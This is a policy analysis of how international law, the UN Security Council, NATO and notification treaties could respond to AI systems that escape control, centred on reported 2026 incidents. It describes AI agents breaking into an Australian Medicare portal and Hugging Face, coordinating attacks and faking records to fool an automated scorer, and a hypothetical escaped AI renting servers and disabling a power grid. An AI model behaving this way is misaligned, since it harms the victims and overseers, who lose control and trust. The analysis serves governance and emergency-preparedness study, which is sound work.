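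Australia's review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. This would address most of the difficulty in the Medicare case, if Australia could enforce a penalty against a foreign company.

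Some scholars would make a state compensate other states for serious cyber harm coming from its territory, even if the state had broken no rule. They would still have to decide how serious the harm must be, how to prove what caused it, and whether the state should pay regardless of fault.

Space law already has a similar rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for the space activities of their private companies, and under a 1972 convention the launching state is liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. Canada relied on the convention after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. Under a similar treaty for AI, Australia could claim compensation from the United States for any damage without showing that American officials knew anything about it. The United States would then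 have a strong reason to inspect its AI companies, but just as strong a reason not to sign, because so many of the most capable systems are American.

### A new actor, or a badly contained product?

The law would look more out of date if these agents were non-state actors in their own right. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* comes close to this view when it describes the Medicare model as hacking a state's systems "of its own volition". The Hugging Face attack also supports it, because hundreds of agents organised themselves, pursued a goal their developer had not set and gave up their own chances of success for the group. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

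The other reading starts with the people who set up the runs. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always begins with the tasks, tools and access a human gives it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the Hugging Face affair a normal accident, the kind that complicated systems produce sooner or later. It cites the Morris worm, which a Cornell graduate student wrote and which infected a tenth of the machines on the internet in 1988. American courts convicted the student although he had not meant to cause the damage. The parallel is imperfect because he released the worm on purpose.

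OpenAI's own findings fit the second reading better. The company ran the tests without its usual protections or its monitoring. When it reran them with the instructions and software used with its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

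The Medicare agent was a badly contained company product. It pursued a research task by means it should not have used. Nothing suggests that it was trying to get anything from Australia beyond the data, and a government that wanted to stop it only had to contact OpenAI.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to being an actor, because for several days they acted together while nobody at OpenAI was directing them. But they depended on the company's computers and budgets. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs once it noticed the problem on 19 July. Noticing so late was a serious failure of supervision, but the company could still stop its system.

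Agents that could hide their actions might have been harder to stop. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked records of what the agents had done. All the fakes they found were small tests, and wherever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

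## What could the UN Security Council do about an AI that no one controls?

If a company could not stop its AI system and copies were running in several countries, the Security Council could order every government involved to act. It would have to work through those governments, because it has no engineers, police or soldiers of its own.

### The Charter's procedure

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter lets the Council order sanctions or authorise force. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures to keep matters from getting worse while it decides. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as sanctions. Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that those measures have failed or would be inadequate, so it does not have to try sanctions first.

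The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council largely decides by vote what counts as one. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), lists food crises, the HIV epidemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak among the examples of what the Council has treated as threats. Since these include viruses, which have no intentions, the Council would not have to determine an AI's intentions before acting against it.

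The Council probably could not act against every uncontrolled AI. UNIDIR reads the Council's practice as requiring at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm. An AI that shut down a power grid would easily meet this requirement. One that had only copied itself onto rented computers and was paying its bills might not, even though it would be easiest to stop at that stage. The Council could avoid this problem by declaring that uncontrolled AI systems in general are a danger, as it has done with the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

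Article 41 mentions interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and lawyers have cited these words as a basis for cutting off digital networks. Article 42 refers to "air, sea, or land forces", and it is less clear whether the Council could use it to authorise a cyber operation. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, makes both points.

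Under the UN Charter, governments were to sign agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal, but they never did, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. The Council instead authorises willing states or organisations to use force.

### Rebels, terrorists, pirates and a virus

In September 1993 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement that had rejected the 1992 election results and gone back to war. According to *Embargo imposed against territory not controlled by government*, a report from the time, these were the first UN sanctions on a faction fighting a state. In *Resolution 864* (1993), which it adopted unanimously, the Council found that UNITA's military actions had made the situation in Angola a threat to international peace. It gave UNITA ten days to accept a ceasefire.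 After that, all states had to stop arms and fuel from entering Angola except through places that the Angolan government named.

The Council made demands of UNITA, but it put the embargo's legal duties on the states whose citizens, ships and aircraft might supply UNITA. The rule about points of entry was also useful, because any fuel shipment that arrived elsewhere was illegal, and nobody had to prove it was meant for the rebels.

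Compliance with the sanctions was poor. By 2000 they also covered UNITA's diamonds, bank accounts, foreign offices and the travel of its senior officials (Human Rights Watch, 2000), but UNITA was still trading diamonds for weapons. A ten-member panel of experts made 39 recommendations and named people who had broken the sanctions (United Nations, *Press Briefing*, 2000). Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the sanctions committee, warned that cheap suppliers would "re-emerge from under the rocks" once attention shifted (United Nations, *Chairman of Security Council's Angola Sanctions Committee Briefs Council*, 2000). The war ended only after Angolan troops killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002. The Council lifted the arms embargo that December, according to SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Angola (UNITA)*.

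The Council has since dealt with several other dangers that were not states.

| Target and resolution | What the Council asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Taliban and Al-Qaida, 1267 (1999) | The Taliban must hand over Osama bin Laden, and states must freeze Taliban funds and ground its aircraft. Later resolutions added Al-Qaida, an arms embargo and a travel ban | The Taliban refused. States froze about $112 million in the months after the attacks of September 2001, and much less later |
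| Terrorist finance, 1373 (2001) | All states must make funding terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge | By 2003 every UN member had sent in a report, but the quality of enforcement varied widely |
| Weapons of mass destruction, 1540 (2004) | All states must pass and enforce laws that keep these weapons from non-state actors | More than 180 states have reported, though many still lack some of the laws |
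| Somali piracy, 1816 (2008) | Navies working with Somalia's government may enter its waters to stop pirates | Attacks fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, partly because ships carried armed guards |
| Ebola, 2177 (2014) | States should send help and lift travel restrictions on the affected countries | Help arrived, but Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from those countries the next month |

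Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are closer to legislation than to sanctions, since they bind every state indefinitely and name no particular group. The Council could pass a similar resolution requiring all states to regulate companies that rent out computing power. Resolution 1540 might already cover an AI outside anyone's control, which arguably fits its definition of a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" not acting under a state's lawful authority. But the drafters had people and organisations in mind, and the resolution would apply only if the AI was seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

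The Council's clearest success was against piracy, but the conditions that made it possible might be missing with an AI. Somalia's government had consented, the pirates had to come out to sea where warships could find them, and the naval powers wanted to protect their own trade. The Council declared Ebola a threat but only called on states to lift restrictions, and frightened governments put their own voters first. Governments frightened by a rogue AI might likewise cut their connections to other countries and keep their best engineers at home.

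### Sanctions on a piece of software

Some of the tools the Council used on UNITA fit an AI system better than others. A system spread across rented computers needs chips, electricity, money and hosting, and some government can order the supplier of each to stop providing it.

| Traditional measure | Nearest equivalent for an AI system | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | Ban on supplying it with chips, servers or rented computing time | Well for rented time, which a provider can end within minutes. A ban on new chips would take years to matter |
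| Fuel embargo | Cutting electricity to the buildings where it runs | Well in a building it has to itself. Elsewhere, other customers lose power too |
| Asset freeze | Freezing its bank accounts, digital currency and prepaid hosting credit | Only if investigators can link the accounts to it |
| Ban on buying diamonds | Ban on buying its work | Poorly, since buyers may not know who is selling |
| Closing foreign offices | Closing its accounts with hosting companies and websites | Well for accounts already found |
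| Travel ban | None for the system, though states could apply one to people who help it | A copy crosses a border without a passport |
| Criminal tribunal | None for the system | A court could try only its human helpers |
| Duty to legislate | Laws requiring providers to identify customers, report incidents and be able to disconnect a system | Slowly, but it would also help with the next case |

The Council can direct some of these measures at companies. UNIDIR notes that past resolutions have addressed individuals and groups as well as states. It suggests that the Council could require digital currency exchanges to check customers against its sanctions lists. Lawyers disagree about whether such orders bind a company directly, but the company's own government could enforce them either way.

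Putting an AI on a sanctions list would be difficult. Entries for people give names, aliases, dates of birth and passport numbers, but an AI could open accounts under strangers' names. Investigators could use a digital fingerprint of the model's files to identify exact copies, but changing a single number in those files would change the fingerprint. Under an approach like the points of entry in Angola, providers would rent large amounts of computing power only to customers whose identity they had checked, so they could refuse the AI without having to recognise it.

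Anyone wrongly hit by sanctions against an AI would need a way to appeal. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list, because the authorities had not told him the evidence or given him a fair chance to answer it. The Security Council later appointed an ombudsperson to review such complaints. An AI sanctions committee would need to decide appeals within hours, because a hospital or payments firm that lost its servers through mistaken identity could not wait months for a ruling.

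Sanctions are also meant to persuade their target to change course, which may not work on an AI. In 1993 the Council gave UNITA's leaders ten days to avoid sanctions and offered to review the measures if peace talks made progress. An AI with stable aims might respond to a similar offer. If nobody knows whether it has such aims, the Council can only try to deprive it of what it needs, and advance warning would give it time to move.

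### A case in four countries

Suppose a company in country A, a permanent member of the Council, loses control of an AI system. The system has rented 400 servers, with 160 in A, 120 in B, 80 in C and 40 in D. While looking for more computing power, it disables a fifth country's electricity grid, and several hospitals lose power.

The first sign of such an AI would probably come from a victim or a hosting company, and it might be weeks before anyone understood it. OpenAI did not document its agents' June breach of the Australian portal until August, even though those agents were still running on its own computers. Many hosting companies could each see a few servers behaving oddly and have no reason to connect them with a competitor's servers in another country.

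Someone then has to tell the right government. Security Council Report says that by January 2026, 121 states had named a contact for a UN directory of people to call about cyber incidents. About seventy UN members had not. The directory also does not oblige anyone to call. The company in A might want more facts first, as OpenAI did. A's government might prefer to solve the problem quietly, especially if the system contained military secrets.

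Proof would be harder here than in an ordinary cyber attack, since investigators would have to show that nobody was directing the system. A's rivals might suspect that A was running a covert operation and using the AI as an excuse. A state that had attacked a grid could also falsely blame an escaped AI. Security Council Report notes that digital evidence is often scattered across jurisdictions and that attackers plant false clues. The Council can investigate a situation under Article 34 of the Charter, but it would have to rely on outside experts, and the most useful records would belong to the company and to A.

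The Council does not strictly need that proof. It could find that the attacks threatened the peace, whoever was behind them, and order the same servers disconnected. The sensible resolution would do this and leave blame for later. It might require the four hosts to disconnect listed accounts at a fixed hour, preserve the records and stop new rentals to unidentified customers. Resolution 864 required states to apply the embargo regardless of existing contracts and licences, and similar wording would protect a hosting company that cut off a paying customer.

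The Council would struggle to act quickly or in secret. It condemned the September 11 attacks the next day, but took another sixteen days to adopt resolution 1373, and resolution 1540 took about seven months from the first American proposal. Fifteen delegations and their governments would see the draft of any new resolution, and an AI that had broken into a foreign ministry's email might see it too.

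The resolution would need nine votes and no veto. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so A could veto action against computers on its own territory. It might do so to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres, to protect its company from claims, or because its officials hoped to recover the system intact. Another permanent member could veto the resolution because it did not believe A's account. But A would be in danger too, and would be more likely to accept the resolution, or at least abstain, if the text let each government do the work on its own territory and did not mention fault.

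B, C and D could still act after a veto, because a government does not need the Council's permission to disconnect a server in its own country. But they could not use the Council to compel A. The General Assembly holds a debate within ten working days of a veto and can recommend action, but it cannot order any.

Disconnecting the system in only some of the countries might not be enough. Suppose it can increase its rented servers by 10% a day, which is only a guess. If B, C and D disconnect it but A does not, the remaining 160 servers become 400 again in about ten days. If only D fails to act, recovery from 40 servers takes about 25 days, giving investigators more time to find them. At least one of the four governments could easily miss the deadline. If each had an 80% chance of acting on time, independently of the others, there would be a 41% chance that all four did.

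If D refused to act or had no working government, the Council could authorise other states to go in, preferably with the consent of whatever government there was, as in Somalia. A small team with a court order or a military escort could disconnect 40 servers. Bombing the building could kill its staff and destroy the data of everyone else who used it, while the AI's copies in other countries kept running. Force would not be an option against A, which could veto it and, like all five permanent members, has nuclear weapons.

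The resolution would be easier to monitor than the embargo on UNITA if providers cooperated. Resolution 864 created a committee of all fifteen Security Council members and gave states until 15 October, a month after the vote, to report what they had done. But a committee on an escaped AI would need reports every few hours, from technicians who could tell whether a disconnected account had reopened under another name.

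### Self-defence and NATO

The country whose grid failed might not wait for the Council. Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to keep the peace. The article does not specify who must carry out the attack. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. But the Council had recognised the right of self-defence after Al-Qaida's attacks of September 2001.

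Some governments go further and say that a victim state may use force against a group on foreign soil if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this argument to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Mexico and Brazil, among other states, have objected that the doctrine weakens the Charter's ban on force and lets powerful countries judge weaker ones.

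An escaped AI would strain the doctrine further, because it might be unclear whether an armed attack had taken place. UNIDIR thinks that destroying or shutting down a power plant by computer could count as one, but that purely economic harm is much less certain. In a statement collected by the Cyber Policy Portal, one government accepts that lawyers could reach different conclusions when nobody knows the attacker or the motive and there is little direct death or destruction. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice also gave weight to the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its mines and missiles specifically at the United States. An AI that disabled a grid while looking for computing power might not have been aiming at anyone.

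Even a government that accepted the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would have to show that force was necessary. It would struggle to do so if it had not first asked the host country to disconnect the servers, because a host that had only just learned of them would be neither unwilling nor unable to act. The argument for force is strongest when the host has refused a clear request and the attacks continue. A cyber operation against the servers would be less destructive than an air strike, but it would still be an intrusion into another country.

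NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, can act without the Council's approval. Under Article 5 of its treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member decides what help to give. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in September 2001, so the attacker does not have to be a state. They agreed in 2021 that a series of serious cyber attacks might together amount to an armed attack. But when Albania considered invoking Article 5 after a 2022 cyber attack that it blamed on Iran, it decided against it.

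In the case above, NATO could help most in modest ways. A member whose grid had failed could call a consultation under Article 4, and allies could share intelligence and send specialists to restore its networks. They could also agree to disconnect the system in all their countries at the same hour, which would be largely effective if most of the countries hosting it were members. Russia and China could not veto NATO's decisions, but they would not be bound by them. Every ally must agree to a decision, so one hesitant government could hold up the rest.

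### Notice and planning

Every response depends on somebody telling other governments in time. The best-known model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came out of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after alarms had gone off at a nuclear plant in Sweden. The convention was in force by October. It requires a state to notify those at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and must have a contact point that other states know about.

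A similar treaty for AI would need an equally definite trigger, which could be modelled on the World Health Organization's rules on disease. Under those rules, officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours. For AI, governments could ask whether the developer has failed to stop the system, whether copies are running outside the developer's computers, whether the system has entered somebody else's network and whether it is obtaining money or computing power. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met at least two of these tests.

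States can still stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that there had been an accident. The nuclear convention has the advantage that radioactive dust drifts over borders, where other countries can measure it. They could not detect a runaway AI this way. Hosting companies, banks and victims would hold the equivalent evidence, so a treaty should let them report directly to an international contact point without waiting for their governments.

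Planning for such an emergency is still at an early stage. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also disagreed about which warning signs to watch. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, tracking of computing resources, protection for whistleblowers and regular exercises, and ask governments to consider mandatory reporting. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that policymakers have no shared, workable understanding of the term "loss of control", although California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice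 for general-purpose AI both refer to it.

National governments have done more than international bodies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency, including loss of control, and drew on methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. China includes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a Chinese technical committee issued a response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In a May 2026 framework, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute distinguishes responding to an escaped system from resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to survive one.

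These plans mostly assume that one government is in charge. In RAND's crisis exercises, for example, participants play senior American officials. An exercise for the case above would need officials from all four host countries, the hosting companies and the Council's own staff, working under a time limit. It could show fairly cheaply whether the contact numbers work at night and which of the four governments can legally disconnect a paying customer.

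## What have the Security Council and the major powers done about AI so far?

The Security Council has discussed AI often but has not used its power to give orders about it. A minister or president chaired five of its meetings on AI between July 2023 and November 2026. As far as the published accounts show, none of these meetings produced a resolution.

| Meeting | Chair | Main briefers | What they mainly asked for |
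|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | UN Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | A UN body for AI, better tests of models, human control of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | International guardrails, open models, public investment in research |
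| September 2025 | Lee Jae-myung, president of South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Yejin Choi of Stanford | A ban on weapons that kill without human control, research on safe AI, wider access to the technology |
| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Licensing, common tests, incident reporting |
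| 24 November 2026 | Edgars Rinkēvičs, president of Latvia | Guterres | A treaty on autonomous weapons, direct lines between governments |

The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the president can choose the subject of a showpiece meeting. All five meetings came about this way. Each one shows that a single government wanted to discuss AI, whereas a resolution would need nine votes and no veto.

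### General debates, 2023 to 2025

Cleverly opened the Council's first meeting on AI by saying that governments "urgently need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss it.

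Members also held Arria-formula meetings, informal meetings that any member can organise and that cannot take decisions. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) mentions one that Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted in December 2023 on subjects including AI and hate speech.

The American position changed the most. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and that December the United States called the Council's second formal meeting on the subject. In September 2025, under a new administration, the United States rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center, an American think tank, contrasts this with what the United States had promoted at the December meeting. Russia still thought that the Council would duplicate work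 elsewhere.

The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records that Guterres asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 at South Korea's debate in September 2025. Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international review of AI safety, spoke about loss of control, saying that some AI systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably follow instructions. The transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows that he also asked for technology that would let countries that distrust each other check compliance with agreements. Choi wanted smaller models that learn from less data, so that more countries could build their own.

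The governments that replied raised a wide range of issues, including disinformation, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, peacekeeping, health care and the climate. Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat". The Stimson Center concluded that the Council needed to narrow its focus if it was going to do more. Slovenia suggested that the Council receive regular briefings on how AI affects the conflicts already on its agenda.

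Slovenia tried again on 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, with a joint statement that France, Denmark and Greece supported. According to the Stimson Center, the statement recalls the Council's primary responsibility for peace, says that any use of AI must follow international law, and says that members will "remain seized" of AI's implications, meaning they will keep the subject under review. It also describes AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats. It takes no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center considers this vagueness useful because interested members can return to the subject without first settling whether the Council has authority over it.

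The statement is still a weak foundation because four of the Council's fifteen members cannot speak for the whole body. France was the only permanent member among the four. Slovenia left the Council that night, and Denmark's and Greece's terms end in December 2026.

### The meeting on loss of control

The meeting of 23 September 2026 had a much narrower subject. It was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people might lose control of it. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists four questions that members received in advance:

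- What risks does rapid progress in AI pose to world peace?
- How should states and non-state actors respond?
- Which diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the threats?
- How can anyone evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them?

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Barrot explains why France called the meeting. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had entered outside systems during tests. France concluded that models could act outside their designers' limits and that this was a real threat. Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

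France, however, based its case for the Council's involvement on the argument that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This argument has a safer legal basis because the Council has legislated on such weapons before, but it concerns people who misuse AI and does not settle when an AI that acts without orders becomes a threat to the peace.

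Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. He told the Council that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He called these "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. He said the race is a choice, and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. He called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

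Altman, who attended in person, said that people might lose control of AI, or that a person, company or country might use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he asked for accountable governments to set standards, through democratic processes, on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. He also said OpenAI had previously slowed its own development because of safety concerns.

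Amodei told the Council by video that AI needed only another year or two of progress at the present rate, and perhaps less, to reach the level of his "country of geniuses". He considered misuse and loss of control serious enough to concern the Security Council as well as ministries of economics and technology. dpa-AFX (2026) reports his three suggestions: narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology; and common global standards for testing models. He also wanted an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

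The ban would probably be the easiest of these to agree on, but it would add the least to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, and the Council's resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw their development by non-state actors. A new agreement could still be useful if it required governments to have models tested before release for the ability to help develop these weapons. Incident reporting would add more, because governments have no general duty to warn one another about an AI that has escaped.

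Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, which AI agents had attacked. He also wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI". By this he meant that attackers might have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries might have better AI than the rest. He recommended open-source models, which any organisation can download and use to defend itself. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, so he had a commercial reason to recommend them, though the company had used AI to defend itself. He also complained that "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" frightened the public and led to bad decisions.

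Amodei's "country of geniuses" is an example of that framing. Barrot gave another later in the meeting when he compared today's AI with HAL 9000, the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nobody seems to have proposed that the Council treat an AI system as a party to be addressed. The briefers' requests were all about what governments and companies should do.

### How governments replied

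Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), he argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that people do not yet fully understand. He wanted each government to develop its own expertise and institutions, and to limit international cooperation to sharing good practice. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States would instead monitor AI through the Department of Justice, according to The Times of Israel.

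Kratsios's argument is somewhat persuasive against detailed technical rules, which could be out of date within months, but less so against incident reporting, since governments already report unusual disease outbreaks before anyone understands them.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, arrangements for emergencies and cooperation across borders. His stated position was much closer to what the briefers had asked for. But China also urged all countries to promote open source and open ecosystems, according to Orain's *Kontrola galdu aurretik AA arautzeko beharraz ohartarazi dute NBE gobernuek* (2026). This policy suits Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading open models, and appeals to countries that worry about depending on American firms. However, it makes emergency response harder, because no government can recall a model that thousands of people have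 downloaded.

Britain and France sided with the briefers. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said technology leaders were right to tell governments plainly not to leave them to prevent disasters alone. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Barrot compared the present with the start of the atomic age and said governments should regulate AI as they had regulated the atom.

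No Chinese company was among the briefers. *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a French official named the four speakers the day before. The list included three companies, all based in the United States, though Hugging Face has French founders. Fu spoke for the Chinese government. Zeng, an academic who spoke in 2023, appears to be the only briefer from China at any of these meetings. The Council therefore heard directly from American companies about how they test and contain their models, but had to rely on a diplomat for information about China, the other leading AI power.

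### "Aware but unwired"

The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired* (2026) tries to explain why so much discussion has led to so little action. The Council's founders designed it to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct other states could trace to them. AI can involve private companies, software that outsiders cannot easily observe and computers in several countries, so it may be unclear who did what. The paper identifies five practical gaps.

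| Gap | What could help |
|---|---|
| The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI | Recurring briefings |
| Its work on particular countries does not consistently consider AI | Including AI in the analysis of each conflict |
| Its existing bodies struggle to establish responsibility | Asking expert panels to look for violations that involve AI |
| Nobody has worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace | Clarifying how AI relates to Article 39 of the Charter |
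| It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI itself | Using AI in early warning, mediation and sanctions monitoring |

One of Barrot's statements shows the lack of expertise. He wrote in October that OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. By then, outside investigators had reported that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were looking for clues about the scorer. The difference matters when deciding what to ask of OpenAI, because guarding the answers more closely would not have prevented the attack.

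The point about attribution is a less convincing explanation of the Council's inaction, because the Council can declare a threat to the peace without deciding who is to blame, as it did with Ebola. Politics explains more. The paper also says that the Council has most of the machinery it needs but lacks the will to adapt it. The permanent members don't agree enough to create a new committee or agenda item on AI, so the paper recommends adapting what already exists. According to the paper, they are likely to resist rules on military AI, which they are developing themselves, and to accept more readily the use of AI in peacekeeping and conflict prevention. This seems realistic, but it means the Council would start with the uses of AI that worry people least.

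The paper also argues that speeches can matter even without a resolution. When governments repeat a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the General Assembly, they provide evidence of what they believe the law requires, which can slowly contribute to customary law. However, customary law also depends on what states do. The United States' repeated refusal of global governance is part of the evidence too.

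The Council's record on climate change is a discouraging precedent for AI. Britain called the first debate on the subject in 2007, and members returned to the subject many times. In December 2021, twelve of the fifteen members voted for a resolution on climate and security, but Russia vetoed it.

### The debate of November 2026

Latvia's meeting on 24 November covered a much wider subject, "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". It was an open debate, in which countries outside the Council can also speak, and it ran into a second day. The discussion shifted from loss of control back towards the use of AI in war.

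Guterres said that civilian deaths must never be blamed on an algorithm, according to Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). He asked for direct lines of communication between governments to prevent miscalculation, and said that the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest responsibility. He also warned about the concentration of power in a few countries and companies.

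Several governments were more worried about armed groups. India was gravely concerned about terrorists and other non-state actors misusing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* reports that the Saudi delegation gave a similar warning and wanted developers to disclose what their systems can do and where they fail. The non-state actors in these speeches are human groups that use AI. The Council has imposed sanctions on terrorists and other armed groups since the 1990s. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) describes broad agreement that people should oversee AI and that it cannot replace diplomacy, but mentions no decision.

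Six days earlier, on 18 November, the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security had met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group cannot order anything, but it could give diplomats a place to question engineers before an emergency, which would partly close the first gap described in *Aware but Unwired*.

### Washington and Beijing

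The United States and China made their most concrete commitment on AI outside the Council, when their presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva that May. Before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. At the meeting, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

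The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement. It is unclear what the talks have achieved or whether either government has used the channel. Two months after the announcement, Guterres was still asking for direct lines between governments.

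The channel would not have helped with the incidents of summer 2026, because the known victims were mostly American companies and the Australian government. It would matter if an American company's AI agent damaged a power grid in China. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and an early call from Washington, backed by the company's records, could persuade them to wait. In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

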